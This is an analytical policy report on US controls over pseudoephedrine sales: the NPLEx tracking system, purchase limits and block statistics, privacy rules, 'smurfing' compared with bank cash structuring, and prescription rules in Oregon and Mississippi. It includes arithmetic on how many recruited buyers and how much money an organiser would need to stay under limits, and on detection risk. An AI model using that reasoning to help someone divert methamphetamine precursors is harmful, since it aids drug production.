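The clerk first scans or types in the customer's identification and enters the product. The shop's computer sends these details to NPLEx, which finds earlier purchases under the same identity in every linked shop, including shops in other states that use the system. It then calculates two totals, one for that day and one for a moving window of 30 days. If D is what the customer has already bought that day, M is what they have bought in the window, and q is the new purchase, all in grams, the system allows the sale when

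D + q ≤ 3.6 and M + q ≤ 9.

Some states set lower limits, and the system applies those instead. It can also check whether the customer is old enough and, in some states, whether they have been convicted of making methamphetamine. If the sale passes every check, the customer signs and takes the tablets. Otherwise, the clerk gets a stop-sale alert and should refuse the sale.

The clerk can override the alert in certain circumstances, such as a threat of violence. NPLEx then records the sale as an "exceedance", so police can find it later. The override addresses a trade association's concern that clerks using the paper system could be in danger if they challenged a customer. If the system goes down, a shop may need another way to record sales. Michigan's *House Bill No. 4947*, for example, provides for a written log or another electronic record until the connection is back.

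Suppose a buyer uses pharmacies A and B in one state and pharmacy C in a neighboring state, and both states use NPLEx and apply the federal limits.

| Date | Pharmacy | Grams requested | Day's total if sold | 30-day total if sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Allowed |
| 8 March | B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | Allowed |
| 8 March | C | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | Blocked (daily limit) |
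| 15 March | C | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | Allowed |
| 22 March | A | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | Blocked (30-day limit) |
| 22 March | A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8.4 | Allowed |
| 1 April | B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.4 | Allowed |

By 1 April the first purchase has dropped out of the window, so the buyer's total is 6 grams and they can buy 3 more. If the count restarted every calendar month, as it does for chemical distributors, the buyer would have had a new 9-gram allowance that day.

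With paper logs, the buyer could have made all of the first five purchases and had 12 grams by 22 March. No single pharmacy's log would have shown more than 4.8 grams.

### How many sales it blocks

GAO obtained figures for the early years from Appriss, the company that developed the software.

| Period | States | Purchases | Grams sold | Blocks | Grams blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 11 | 15,479,147 | 31.1 million | 435,406 | 1.14 million |
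| January to July 2012 | 17 | 18,729,125 | 38.7 million | 500,031 | 1.41 million |

There was about one block for every 36 purchases in 2011 and one for every 37 in 2012. The totals rose mainly because more states had joined.

The blocked sales in the table for 2011 total 484,325 boxes, but in February 2012 the Hawaii Food Industry Association told state senators that NPLEx had blocked more than 850,000 boxes in 2011. The association described its figure as nationwide, so it may include shops that used the system in states that did not require it, but its testimony did not explain the difference.

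More recent totals come from organizations that promote the system. The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators (NADDI), which distributes it to the states, counted 1,788,808 blocked boxes in 2017. For 2024, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, reported nearly 2 million blocked boxes containing more than 5 million grams (CHPA, 2025). It had reported the same rounded figures for 2023, so the number of blocked boxes appears to have changed little in recent years.

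Thirty-eight states required electronic tracking in both 2025 and April 2026, according to Chain Drug Review's *CHPA lauds Tennessee as it modernizes cold and allergy restrictions*. Some shops in New York and California use NPLEx voluntarily. Equifax, which now operates NPLEx, estimates on an undated page titled *NPLEx* that the system records 80 per cent of American pseudoephedrine sales. A buyer who reaches the limit can therefore still try a shop that doesn't use the system.

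### What a block means

A block is a refused attempt to buy, and one person can make several, so the 2024 total doesn't show that blocks kept more than 5 million grams from "potential criminals", as CHPA writes. The buyer in the example accounts for two blocks and 4.8 grams, but left with a smaller box minutes after the second refusal and bought another full box ten days later.

Some blocked customers are innocent. They may be buying for a family or may have lost track of what they bought three weeks earlier. Others may be blocked because a clerk made a mistake. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2101* (2026) requires a pharmacy that logs a sale in error to correct the entry, because the customer might otherwise be turned away the next time.

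Officials in Oklahoma found that as many as 60 per cent of blocked buyers had criminal records, many for drug offences, according to the food industry's testimony in Hawaii. That suggests that blocks pick out a suspicious group. But a criminal record doesn't prove that a buyer wanted the tablets to make methamphetamine, and at least 40 per cent of the blocked buyers had no record.

According to the same testimony, electronic tracking cut illegal sales by more than 90 per cent in a Florida trial. A system that refuses sales above the limit will reduce such sales almost by definition, so this figure does not show whether the tablets reached drug makers in another way, for instance through recruited buyers who each stayed within the limit.

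The system does not block buyers who stay within the limit. Someone who bought 9 grams every 30 days would collect about 110 grams a year without triggering an alert. Maesaka-Hirata (2012), then director of Hawaii's public safety department, complained of this gap in *Testimony on Senate Bill 2474*. Hawaii's own tracking programme, which then collected sales data monthly, did not report people who bought just under the limits. Buyers can also get around the limit with false identities, because the system adds up purchases by identity. In Tennessee, at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the system blocked them once.

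A yearly limit would catch some steady buyers because it counts purchases over a longer period. Tennessee has one, and the 2026 bill originally proposed raising it from 43.2 to 61.2 grams, but an amendment dropped that change. Mass Market Retailers' *Kentucky expands access to OTC medications with PSE* describes a bill to remove Kentucky's yearly limit. Illinois has raised its daily limit from 3 to 3.6 grams, according to Chain Drug Review's *Illinois expands consumer access to PSE*. These changes help people with chronic allergies, but they also let a diverter who spreads out purchases buy more without triggering an alert.

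### The medicine makers pay

States and pharmacies pay nothing to use NPLEx, apart from equipment and internet access. The makers of pseudoephedrine products fund it, and originally did so through CHPA. By March 2010, Kansas had become the fifth state to choose NPLEx, after Missouri, Illinois, Kentucky and Louisiana, according to Pink Sheet's *Kansas selects NPLEx to track PSE purchases*. Equifax now runs the system, which Appriss built.

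Some states were considering a prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine, which would have cut sales, and the industry offered electronic tracking as an alternative. This commercial motive doesn't make the system ineffective, but it is a reason to be careful with the industry's own descriptions of its success.

Voluntary funding also lets some manufacturers benefit without paying. GAO warned in 2013 that the industry's support might not last. In 2025 Mississippi became the first state to require every manufacturer to contribute. On 1 October that year, the system stopped processing products from companies that did not take part, according to the National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS, 2025). Illinois has since made all manufacturers pay too.

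Tennessee's bill, which the governor signed in April 2026, charges manufacturers a monthly fee from January 2027. The system's administrator sets the fee but may not raise it by 10 per cent or more in a year unless its costs justify the increase. If NPLEx closes or stops being free to the state, pharmacies must switch to Tennessee's own system once they have the equipment. Without this fallback, the state could not enforce its sales limits electronically if a private company withdrew.

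### What police can see

With an electronic log, police don't have to visit pharmacies to copy records. They can search NPLEx online by person or store, or place a watch on someone and receive an email when that person buys or tries to buy pseudoephedrine. A narcotics task force in Tennessee placed a watch on someone it already suspected. After an alert, officers investigated and found that the suspect had sold the tablets to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi.

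Equifax also offers police a near-live feed from up to five shops, along with tools for finding groups of people who buy together. These tools could help police detect split purchasing, which the limits on individuals cannot catch, but the company's page gives no figures for how many groups they have exposed or how often they point to innocent people. Several officers told GAO that they relied more on informants, tip lines and traffic stops than on the log to find suspects. They used the log afterwards to estimate how much pseudoephedrine a suspect had bought and to identify shops that might have video of the purchases.

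Blocking a sale can make an investigation harder. Indiana and Tennessee used to have systems that let an excessive sale go through and reported it to police. The completed sale was an offence, so officers could arrest the buyer or seek a warrant to search the buyer's home. After the states moved to NPLEx, which blocks such sales, officers told GAO that finding and investigating suspects took longer. The choice is between stopping a few grams now and perhaps finding a laboratory later. For most shops, refusing is the safer rule, because police may not follow up a completed sale before somebody uses the tablets.

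In November 2012, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Phil Roe asked the Justice Department to investigate NPLEx because of officers' complaints, including about access to its data. The department was still considering the request when GAO published its report.

### Privacy

When the DEA asked for comments on its 2006 rules, the main privacy complaint was that customers signing a paper logbook could read the names and addresses of earlier buyers. One pharmacist considered it an invasion of privacy to ask for identification and record the details at all. Another commenter replied that people had bought these medicines from open shelves for years, and that buying a decongestant reveals little about anyone's health because it treats so many conditions.

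The DEA answered that the act required the identification and the log, so the agency had no power to drop them. It also declined to define "access" or "share" for log entries, arguing that a strict definition could hinder sales because shop layouts vary so much. It did not settle whether the federal medical privacy law covers the logs, since another department enforces that law.

Electronic logs largely prevent customers from reading other people's entries, but they put far more information in one place. Equifax reports more than 120,000 transactions a day, or about 44 million a year, presumably nearly all by people treating congestion. The main protection is a limit on how the data can be used. Federal rules allow shops to disclose log entries to the DEA and to state and local police, and otherwise prohibit using them except to enforce the drug laws or recall a product. Tennessee allows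 only police, health professionals and pharmacists to use the data, and only to control methamphetamine precursors.

These rules should prevent an employer or an advertiser from looking up somebody's purchases. They do less to prevent excessive police searches, because shops disclose entries to police "as appropriate" under the federal rule, which does not mention a warrant. The rule also protects shops from lawsuits when they hand over records in good faith. Shops must keep each entry for at least two years, but the rule sets no deadline for deleting it. A maximum retention period would be a reasonable addition, since checking a 30-day purchase limit requires only 30 days of records, and even a yearly limit requires only a year's.

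## Splitting purchases across many buyers

A pharmacy log totals each person's purchases, so the simplest way around it is to send more people. Drug dealers were already using this method on American banks in the 1980s, which is where the word "smurfing" comes from.

### From bank deposits to cold tablets

A 1970 law requires American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The report includes the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation. To avoid giving these details, people with drug money split the cash into smaller amounts and sent couriers from bank to bank to change it into cashier's checks. The couriers were called smurfs, after the little blue cartoon characters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smurf-Buster Role Makes Banks Edgy* (1985). A good smurf could visit 20 banks and change $150,000 in a day, usually for a 3 per cent commission.

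In March 1985 a federal court in Los Angeles convicted seven people of laundering $9.1 million through more than 500 bank branches. Banks did not have to report transactions of $10,000 or less, so moving that sum unreported would have taken at least 910 transactions. Tellers learned to distrust sums just under the limit, so launderers cut their deposits to $7,000 and even $5,000, according to a 1985 Business Week article quoted in A Way with Words' *smurfing*. Smaller deposits attracted less attention, but at $5,000 each, the same $9.1 million would have taken 1,820 deposits.

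Banks now have to add some of these deposits together. eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat cash transactions across all its domestic branches as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. If two couriers each deposit $6,000 of the same dealer's money at different branches, the bank must report $12,000, but only if it knows that the money has a common owner. The rule doesn't combine deposits at different banks, so a smurf who deposits $7,500 at each of 20 banks stays below the threshold at all of them.

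Congress addressed this gap in October 1986 by making the splitting itself a crime. The statute, published on govinfo as *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who splits transactions at one or more banks to evade the reports, or helps somebody else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The money need not come from crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to evade the reports. In one Los Angeles case from before the statute, a smurf objected to the report on the ground that his transaction was under $10,000, and prosecutors used his knowledge of the limit as evidence that he meant to evade it.

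The head of FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects these reports, said officials might raise the reporting threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). The Treasury is also considering whether to take account of how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A Senate bill would set the threshold at $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). Banks would then file fewer reports on innocent customers, but a launderer could move $9.1 million in 304 unreported transactions instead of 910.

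The government has instead lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The same launderer would need more than 9,100 transactions to stay below that range.

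### How many buyers, and at what risk

The same arithmetic applies to cold tablets. If each buyer can get at most c grams, an organiser who wants Q grams needs at least

n = Q ÷ c, rounded up

buyers. If the organiser pays each of them a fee f, recruitment costs n × f, on top of the price of the tablets. In Fresno County, California, a couple paid homeless people about $30 each to go from store to store, according to the National Drug Intelligence Center's *Pseudoephedrine Smurfing Fuels Surge in Large-Scale Methamphetamine Production in California* (2009). At that fee and the federal cap of 9 grams in 30 days, 900 grams a month takes 100 buyers and $3,000.

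More buyers also mean more chances of getting caught. If police catch each buyer independently with probability p, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Grams wanted in a month | Buyers | Fees at $30 | At least one caught if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | $300 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 450 | 50 | $1,500 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 900 | 100 | $3,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

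The risk builds up over time. At p = 0.1 per cent a month, a group of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one member in the first month, and about a 70 per cent chance over a year.

An electronic log barely raises p for a buyer who stays within the cap. Most of the risk comes from alert pharmacists, informants and traffic stops. These risks are also not independent across buyers. If ten recruits travel in one van and police have a 1 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that anyone gets caught is 1 per cent, rather than the roughly 10 per cent it would be if they travelled separately at the same risk, but the police would find all ten together.

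The formula also counts one arrest as a success, but whether that arrest leads to anyone else matters more. A recruit found on the street may know very little about the organiser, who can hire a replacement for another $30.

### Linking buyers, and the families it would flag

Suppose police have an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each of 100 buyers. On average they catch one, and they have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If shared addresses, payments or purchase times connect all the buyers, that chance stays the same, but catching any one buyer exposes the whole group, so the average rises to about 63.

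Links could also block sales in advance. If the 9-gram cap applied to an address instead of a person, the organiser would need 100 addresses, and ten recruits living at the same shelter could buy only 9 grams between them. But the shelter's other residents would have to share that same 9 grams, and a couple who both had hay fever would have only one allowance between them.

The number of innocent people affected could be large. In testimony submitted at the same Hawaii hearing as Maesaka-Hirata's, the food industry estimated that 16 million Americans use pseudoephedrine each year. The GAO figures for the first seven months of 2012 work out to about 2.7 million purchases a month in 17 states. If those purchases came from 2 million households, and one innocent household in 200 exceeded a shared limit, the rule would flag 10,000 innocent households a month. If it also caught 80 of 100 buying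 groups, fewer than one flag in 100 would point to a real group.

Matching on timing alone would be worse. If one sale in 20 happened within five minutes of another at the same pharmacy, about 135,000 sales a month would match. Combining address, payment and timing doesn't necessarily help, because families live together, share bank cards and shop together.

Links between people who live apart are more useful. One card might pay for customers from several addresses, or the same few customers might appear minutes apart at one pharmacy after another. If only one innocent household in 20,000 fitted such a pattern, perhaps because somebody was shopping for elderly neighbours, there would be 100 false flags. If the rule still found 60 of the 100 groups, more than a third of its flags would be correct. These rates are invented, but they show why the choice of link matters more than the number of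 links. A flag that is right a third of the time can justify a closer look but would hardly justify an arrest.

Banks learned early that acting on a single odd sign can get an innocent customer arrested. A security officer at Suburban Trust in Maryland called the police about a customer with $800 in sequentially numbered notes, and they arrested him on suspicion of robbery. The money was his tax refund, which he had cashed at the Treasury. He sued the bank for invasion of privacy and won.

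### The market in cold tablets

GAO found that buying groups varied widely in size. Some methamphetamine users asked relatives or friends to buy tablets for them. Larger groups sold to brokers, who often supplied Mexican trafficking organisations that had big laboratories in California. Recruited buyers included elderly people, students, homeless people, gang members and people with mental disabilities.

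The California groups became prominent in late 2007, as Mexico restricted imports of the raw chemical. By 2009, police in 21 large Californian cities were reporting more of this buying, and some Los Angeles groups were sending tablets to producers in Mexico. Investigators found about 10,000 empty blister packs at one dump in Merced County. For these producers, thousands of small retail purchases could now replace bulk supply.

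In *Meth thrives despite tracking*, a January 2011 Associated Press investigation, Salter argued that electronic tracking had created a profitable resale market. A box of cold medicine that cost $7 or $8 at the pharmacy sold for $40 or $50. A DEA agent described buyers who spent all week buying up to the limit, using a satellite navigation unit and a list of every pharmacy. A longer version of the story, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Meth battle fuels black market for cold medicine*, adds that some buyers were students who had no interest in the drug and just wanted beer money.

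Other evidence supports these prices. GAO gives a resale range of $30 to $100 a box, and in a Texas case the U.S. Department of Justice said the organiser generally paid $50. The average box in GAO's 2011 sales data held about 2 grams, so 900 grams would cost about $22,500 at $50 a box, roughly $19,000 more than in the shops. That markup is over six times the cost of the recruits in the Fresno example, so $30 a person was probably near the lowest rate recruits were paid.

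The markup suggests the cap was working, since nobody would pay $50 for an $8 box they could easily buy themselves. But the markup also paid the recruits who got around the cap. A tighter limit would make tablets scarcer for drug makers and raise the reward for selling to them.

Salter's evidence that tracking made the methamphetamine problem worse is weaker. Incidents such as laboratory discoveries and arrests rose 34 per cent nationally in 2009, and 67 per cent in the three states that had tracked sales electronically since at least 2008. But incidents in Arkansas, one of the three, rose 34 per cent, the same as nationally, and Oklahoma's 164 per cent rise followed a very low count two years earlier. Supporters of tracking replied that it helped police find more laboratories, which would also raise the numbers.

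A new small-batch production method was spreading at the same time. It needed less pseudoephedrine, so some users could make their own methamphetamine from one box. If the quantity needed is below the limit per buyer, one buyer is enough, and there is no group to detect by aggregating purchases.

False identities let one person count as several buyers. The Tennessee ring that bought over 664 grams with more than 70 false IDs averaged about 9 grams per ID, so its members seem to have used each identity up to the monthly limit and then dropped it. Eight people could have bought 648 grams in those nine months under their own names. The ring may therefore have used false IDs mainly to avoid having eight real names reach the limit every month. False entries also make the log less reliable as evidence. An advisory board of drug enforcement officials told GAO that prosecutors had come to prefer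 eyewitness accounts and surveillance before filing charges.

### Finding a group in the records

Even so, purchase records have helped convict members of buying groups. In the Texas case, they showed that one buyer had bought at least 101 boxes between February 2008 and May 2009, which would have brought in about $5,000 at $50 each. The case had nine defendants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three More Defendants Sentenced in “Smurfing” Case* (2011). The organiser received the maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the department's *Leader of Pill “Smurfing” Conspiracy Sentenced to 20 Years in Federal Prison* (2010).

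The Sixth Circuit's *USA v. Betsy Hillis* (2016) shows how investigators can link buyers with different names. Pharmacy records showed that Hillis and her codefendants bought pseudoephedrine at or near the same times and places. An investigator compared the pharmacy records with Hillis's bank records and found that her card had been used for about ten pseudoephedrine purchases. It had also been used in shops near pharmacies where her codefendants were buying tablets at around the same time.

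Hillis said that another woman had taken her driving licence and given it to others to use. According to *United States v. Betsy Hillis*, she agreed at trial that the matching card records must be a "terrible coincidence". The jury convicted her, and she received ten years in prison. The log alone could not rule out her defence, because it shows whose licence was presented, not who presented it. The bank records mattered because they also tied her to the purchases.

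Defendants have also challenged the logs themselves. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, prosecutors combined records from Walgreens, Wal-Mart, Target and CVS to show a pattern of movement and buying. The defendant objected that the shops kept the logs because the law required it, not for business, but the trial judge admitted them. In *United States v. Well* (2013), the Eighth Circuit accepted such logs as business records and let stand an agent's testimony that the pattern of purchases was consistent with drug making.

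A group can buy a large quantity without any member exceeding the cap. Courthouse News reported that federal prosecutors had accused 68 people in the St. Louis area of buying more than 141,000 pills. The outlet put the 9-gram monthly limit at 144 pills per person, so 68 people could have bought that total in 15 months while staying within the limit. However, the prosecutors relied on the law against exceeding the limits, so at least some of the buyers presumably did exceed them.

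These cases show that records can help prove a group exists once police suspect somebody. They provide little evidence of how often a search of the records alone would find one, and groups that nobody detected left no court judgments.

### Who stands behind the names

KPBS (2011) reported that CVS agreed to pay the federal government $75 million after a loophole in its tracking system let customers make several separate purchases in one day. Better software can close that loophole, because each customer's purchases were under one name. It would not have stopped the Fresno couple, whose recruits had different names and could each stay within the limit.

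A log enforces a purchase limit on each identity. Enforcing a rule that adds up purchases across a group also requires knowing who is behind each identity. This is crucial for chips because a hidden buyer can register new companies instead of recruiting people to make the purchases.

There are three possible grounds for adding purchases together. The easiest to apply is **shared identity**, where the same person or company appears in each transaction. A computer can check it in seconds, and the customer can usually understand why the shop refused the sale. It works well against someone who goes from shop to shop, but not against someone who recruits other buyers or uses convincing false documents.

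The second is **shared control**. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. Banks can drop that presumption if the companies share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays another's expenses. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. If A deposits $6,000 and B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank must report $11,000.

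The presumption protects an owner whose restaurant and garage really are separate businesses. But the bank relies on what it learns in the ordinary course of business, so a bank that asks few questions will seldom know enough to combine two companies' transactions. The casino version of the rule, in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, limits this excuse a little by treating what employees learn from examining the casino's own books and logs as the casino's knowledge. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make permanent an existing relief from repeated checks on who owns a company customer, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*. That would save banks work, but a bank that checks less often may not notice when a company changes hands.

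A test based on **shared purpose** covers the most cases. The 1986 statute applies to people who split cash to evade the reports, whether or not they share a name, an address or an owner. A similar rule for tablets would cover the Fresno couple and any recruits who knew about the scheme. But a cashier can't see a buyer's purpose, and a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 every Friday may just be banking the week's takings. Purpose is therefore a much better basis for prosecution, when investigators have messages, payments and witnesses, than for refusing a sale.

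Shared control is the hardest of the three to judge in general because so much depends on the seller. A pharmacist who serves hundreds of strangers cannot find out who sent each of them. A bank opening a business account can at least ask who owns the company, and a firm that fills a few very expensive orders a year can visit each buyer and check.

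## Prescriptions versus electronic logs

A limit on how much each person can buy does little to stop an organiser with enough recruits, so Oregon and Mississippi tried to make recruiting harder by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Both states dropped the rule on the same day in 2022.

### A doctor between the buyer and the medicine

Each recruit needs only identification to buy under an electronic log, but a prescription rule also requires approval from a doctor or another health professional. That makes every recruit more expensive, and a doctor may ask questions that a cashier wouldn't. A prescription is more like a licence than a log entry, because someone other than the seller has to agree to the sale.

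Oregon was the first state to adopt the rule, and its governor signed the law in August 2005 (Shepherd, 2005). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2485* (2005) required the state pharmacy board to make pseudoephedrine a controlled drug from 1 July 2006, but let the board change the classification if it did not significantly reduce the number of methamphetamine laboratories. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 512* (2010) introduced a similar rule from 1 July 2010. By the end of 2012, 63 cities and counties in Missouri had local versions of the rule.

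Patients did not always have to see a doctor in person to get a prescription, and the rules set no limit on how much a doctor could prescribe, according to GAO. Doctors and pharmacists could look up a patient's earlier prescriptions in a state database, but Oregon's database did not start until 2011. Even so, police in both states knew of no laboratory that had got its tablets through forged prescriptions, improper prescribing or patients who went from doctor to doctor.

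### Counting laboratories

The usual measure of these policies is the number of laboratory incidents that police report to the DEA. An incident can be a working laboratory, a dump site, or only a find of chemicals or glassware. The figures below for 2004 to 2011 come from GAO. Those for 2014 come from *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016), a University of Kentucky review for an association of state drug regulators.

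| | Control | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | | 24,155 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 | 9,338 |
| Oregon | Prescription from 2006 | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 | 7 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from 2010 | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 | 2 |
| Kentucky | Tracking from 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 | 468 |
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 | 209 |
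| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 | 961 |

National incidents fell by 71 per cent between 2004 and 2007, while the states and Congress were restricting retail sales. Incidents then more than doubled by 2010. Officials told GAO that the main causes of the rise were recruited buyers and the new small-batch production method.

Meth lab incidents rose steeply in Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, the states that had used electronic tracking the longest. Kentucky's count roughly quadrupled between 2008 and 2011. GAO concluded that tracking helped enforce the purchase limits but had not reduced incidents.

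This describes the counts fairly, but it doesn't show that tracking had no effect, because GAO did not estimate how many incidents these states would have had without it. Tennessee is also a poor test of whether blocking sales works, because its earlier system did not block them and the state did not join NPLEx until January 2012.

Oregon's figures need similar care because its incidents had already fallen from 632 to 232 in 2005, when the state moved the tablets behind the counter. The prescription rule took effect the following year.

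### The GAO's estimate for Oregon

GAO built a statistical model to separate the effect of the prescription rule from other causes. Mississippi's law was too recent to include, so the estimate rests on Oregon alone. The method, called **difference in differences**, compares Oregon's change with the change in states that did not adopt the rule:

effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before).

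The model used the base-10 logarithm of incidents per 100,000 people. An effect of d on that scale corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (10^d − 1), so an effect of −1 would mean that Oregon's rate fell by 90 per cent relative to the other states.

GAO left 11 states out of the comparison group because they had adopted policies soon after 2006 or lacked data. The model also adjusted for region, demographics, distance from Mexico, number of police, drug arrests, the number of people in drug treatment and federal money for policing laboratories.

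| Outcome | Effect before adjustment | Effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | −98.7% | −97.4% |
| Small laboratories | −98.5% | −97.0% |

GAO found all four effects statistically significant but published no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how precise the estimates are. It also acknowledged that the comparison states may not show what would have happened in Oregon without the prescription rule. Because the analysis included only one state with the rule, any other change in Oregon at about the same time could look like an effect of the rule.

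The size of the estimate is also hard to reconcile with GAO's own counts. The geometric mean of Oregon's yearly incidents, which suits a logarithmic scale, fell by 91 per cent, from about 323 in 2002–2006 to about 29 in 2007–2010. For Oregon to have fallen by 98.7 per cent relative to the comparison states, incidents in those states would have had to rise about sevenfold. Yet the national yearly average fell by 40 per cent between the same periods. Population growth is much too small to explain the gap.

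GAO checked its result with a **synthetic control**, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Oregon before the law. It also pointed to a reduction, but the mix matched Oregon's earlier counts too poorly to show how large the reduction was. GAO then ran the same test on Washington, Idaho and Nevada as if each had adopted the rule, and found no similar reductions. This is only mildly reassuring, because Oregon would have had a one in four chance of showing the largest drop even if the rule had done nothing and the four states were otherwise alike.

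The model therefore supports the view that Oregon's rule helped, but the figure of 97 per cent deserves little weight.

### Declines next door

Critics of the prescription rule point out that incidents also fell in neighbouring states that did not adopt it. The table uses GAO's incident counts and comparison periods. The last column shows how much further incidents fell in the prescription state. Washington's incidents in 2011 were 6.0 per cent of their 2005 level and Oregon's were 4.7 per cent, so Oregon's remaining share was 21 per cent lower.

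| State | Incidents at start | Incidents in 2011 | Change | Extra fall in the prescription state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oregon (from 2005)** | 232 | 11 | −95% | |
| Washington | 547 | 33 | −94% | 21% |
| Nevada | 86 | 16 | −81% | 75% |
| Idaho | 35 | 8 | −77% | 79% |
| California | 510 | 122 | −76% | 80% |
| **Mississippi (from 2009)** | 960 | 321 | −67% | |
| Louisiana | 163 | 70 | −57% | 22% |
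| Alabama | 673 | 293 | −56% | 23% |
| Arkansas | 671 | 308 | −54% | 27% |
| Tennessee | 1,494 | 2,326 | +56% | 79% |

The apparent effect of requiring prescriptions is about 20 per cent or about 80 per cent, depending on which neighbouring state Oregon or Mississippi is compared with, so these comparisons cannot settle the size of the effect.

Some of the decline in the 2011 counts may also be due to less reporting. Police must report an incident to the DEA only if the DEA pays for the clean-up, and its clean-up funding ran out in February 2011 and did not return until October.

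The missing money cannot explain all of Mississippi's decline, however. In 2010, before the money ran out, incidents rose by 7 to 44 per cent in all four neighbouring states but fell slightly in Mississippi, where the rule was in force for half the year. Mississippi's count also kept falling after the money returned, to 248 in 2012 and 94 in 2013.

In south-east Missouri, where most of the state's local prescription rules applied, incidents fell by nearly half from 2010 to 2011, while the statewide count rose by almost 7 per cent. Missouri has its own clean-up programme, so the gap in DEA money probably mattered less there.

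The rule also affected neighbouring states, because buyers could drive to them. Between October 2011 and August 2012, people with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 pseudoephedrine purchases in nearby states. People with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee between the dates those states joined NPLEx and July 2012. Some of these buyers surely wanted the medicine for colds, but whenever Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine found in a methamphetamine laboratory, it had come from a neighbouring state, most often Washington.

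Arkansas responded in 2011 by requiring a prescription from anyone without Arkansas or active-duty military identification. Alabama passed a law in 2012 requiring one from residents of prescription states. These changes applied Mississippi's rule to its residents when they crossed into either state, which makes Arkansas and Alabama less useful as comparisons. A national prescription rule might have worked better than either state's, since buyers could not have avoided it by visiting a neighbouring state.

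### Studies of Mississippi

Other researchers disagreed with GAO about Oregon. As Freeman and colleagues recount, a 2012 study by James Cunningham and colleagues in *Drug and Alcohol Dependence* compared monthly laboratory seizures in the two prescription states with those in nearby states. It found no significant effect in Oregon, where seizures had almost reached their lowest level months before the rule began, so there were few laboratories left for it to prevent. In Mississippi, where laboratories were still common, seizures fell by 50.2 per cent, with no comparable drop nearby.

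The finding about nearby states seems to contradict the yearly counts, but monthly data can show whether a drop began in July 2010 or in February 2011, when the clean-up money ran out.

In a 2015 study in the *International Journal of Drug Policy*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a synthetic control and estimated that the rule removed 2,637 small laboratories in two years, a reduction of 77 per cent. These figures imply that Mississippi would otherwise have had about 1,700 small laboratories a year, far more than its peak of 960 reported incidents. The estimate therefore depends on laboratories continuing to multiply without the rule, as they did in Tennessee. That is plausible, but it makes the 77 per cent figure less certain.

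The same study found no evidence that the rule raised the price of methamphetamine, probably because imports replaced what the small laboratories had made. Earlier state laws restricting retail sales had similar results. In a 2014 study in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found that these laws cut the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, but saw no sign that people used less methamphetamine.

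Carnevale Associates, a consultancy that reviewed both prescription states in 2015, went further and called the link between the rule and fewer laboratories spurious. According to Freeman and colleagues, it argued mostly that methamphetamine supply and use had stayed high while laboratory counts fell. That is a good objection to the claim that the rule reduced drug use, but a weak one to the claim that it closed laboratories. A user who switches from home-made to imported methamphetamine still uses the drug but no longer risks causing an explosion at home.

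Mississippi's rule probably reduced the number of laboratories by between a fifth and four-fifths. In Oregon, most of the fall came before the rule began, as a result of earlier restrictions and a regional decline, and it is unclear from the evidence how much the rule added.

### What the rule cost patients and doctors

Under a prescription rule, patients buying pseudoephedrine also face the time, travel and fees needed to get the prescription. GAO could not estimate this burden because it varied so much with people's insurance and whether they could telephone their doctor.

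Many people in Mississippi stopped buying pseudoephedrine from pharmacies, which sold or dispensed about 749,000 packages in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 74 per cent. These figures leave out Walmart's non-prescription sales. Sales of phenylephrine, the main substitute available without a prescription, also fell slightly. Some patients may have gone without a decongestant or doubted that phenylephrine would work, and recalls had removed some phenylephrine products from the shops. Others may have bought pseudoephedrine in another state. Many of the earlier sales may also have gone to methamphetamine makers, who had no use for phenylephrine.

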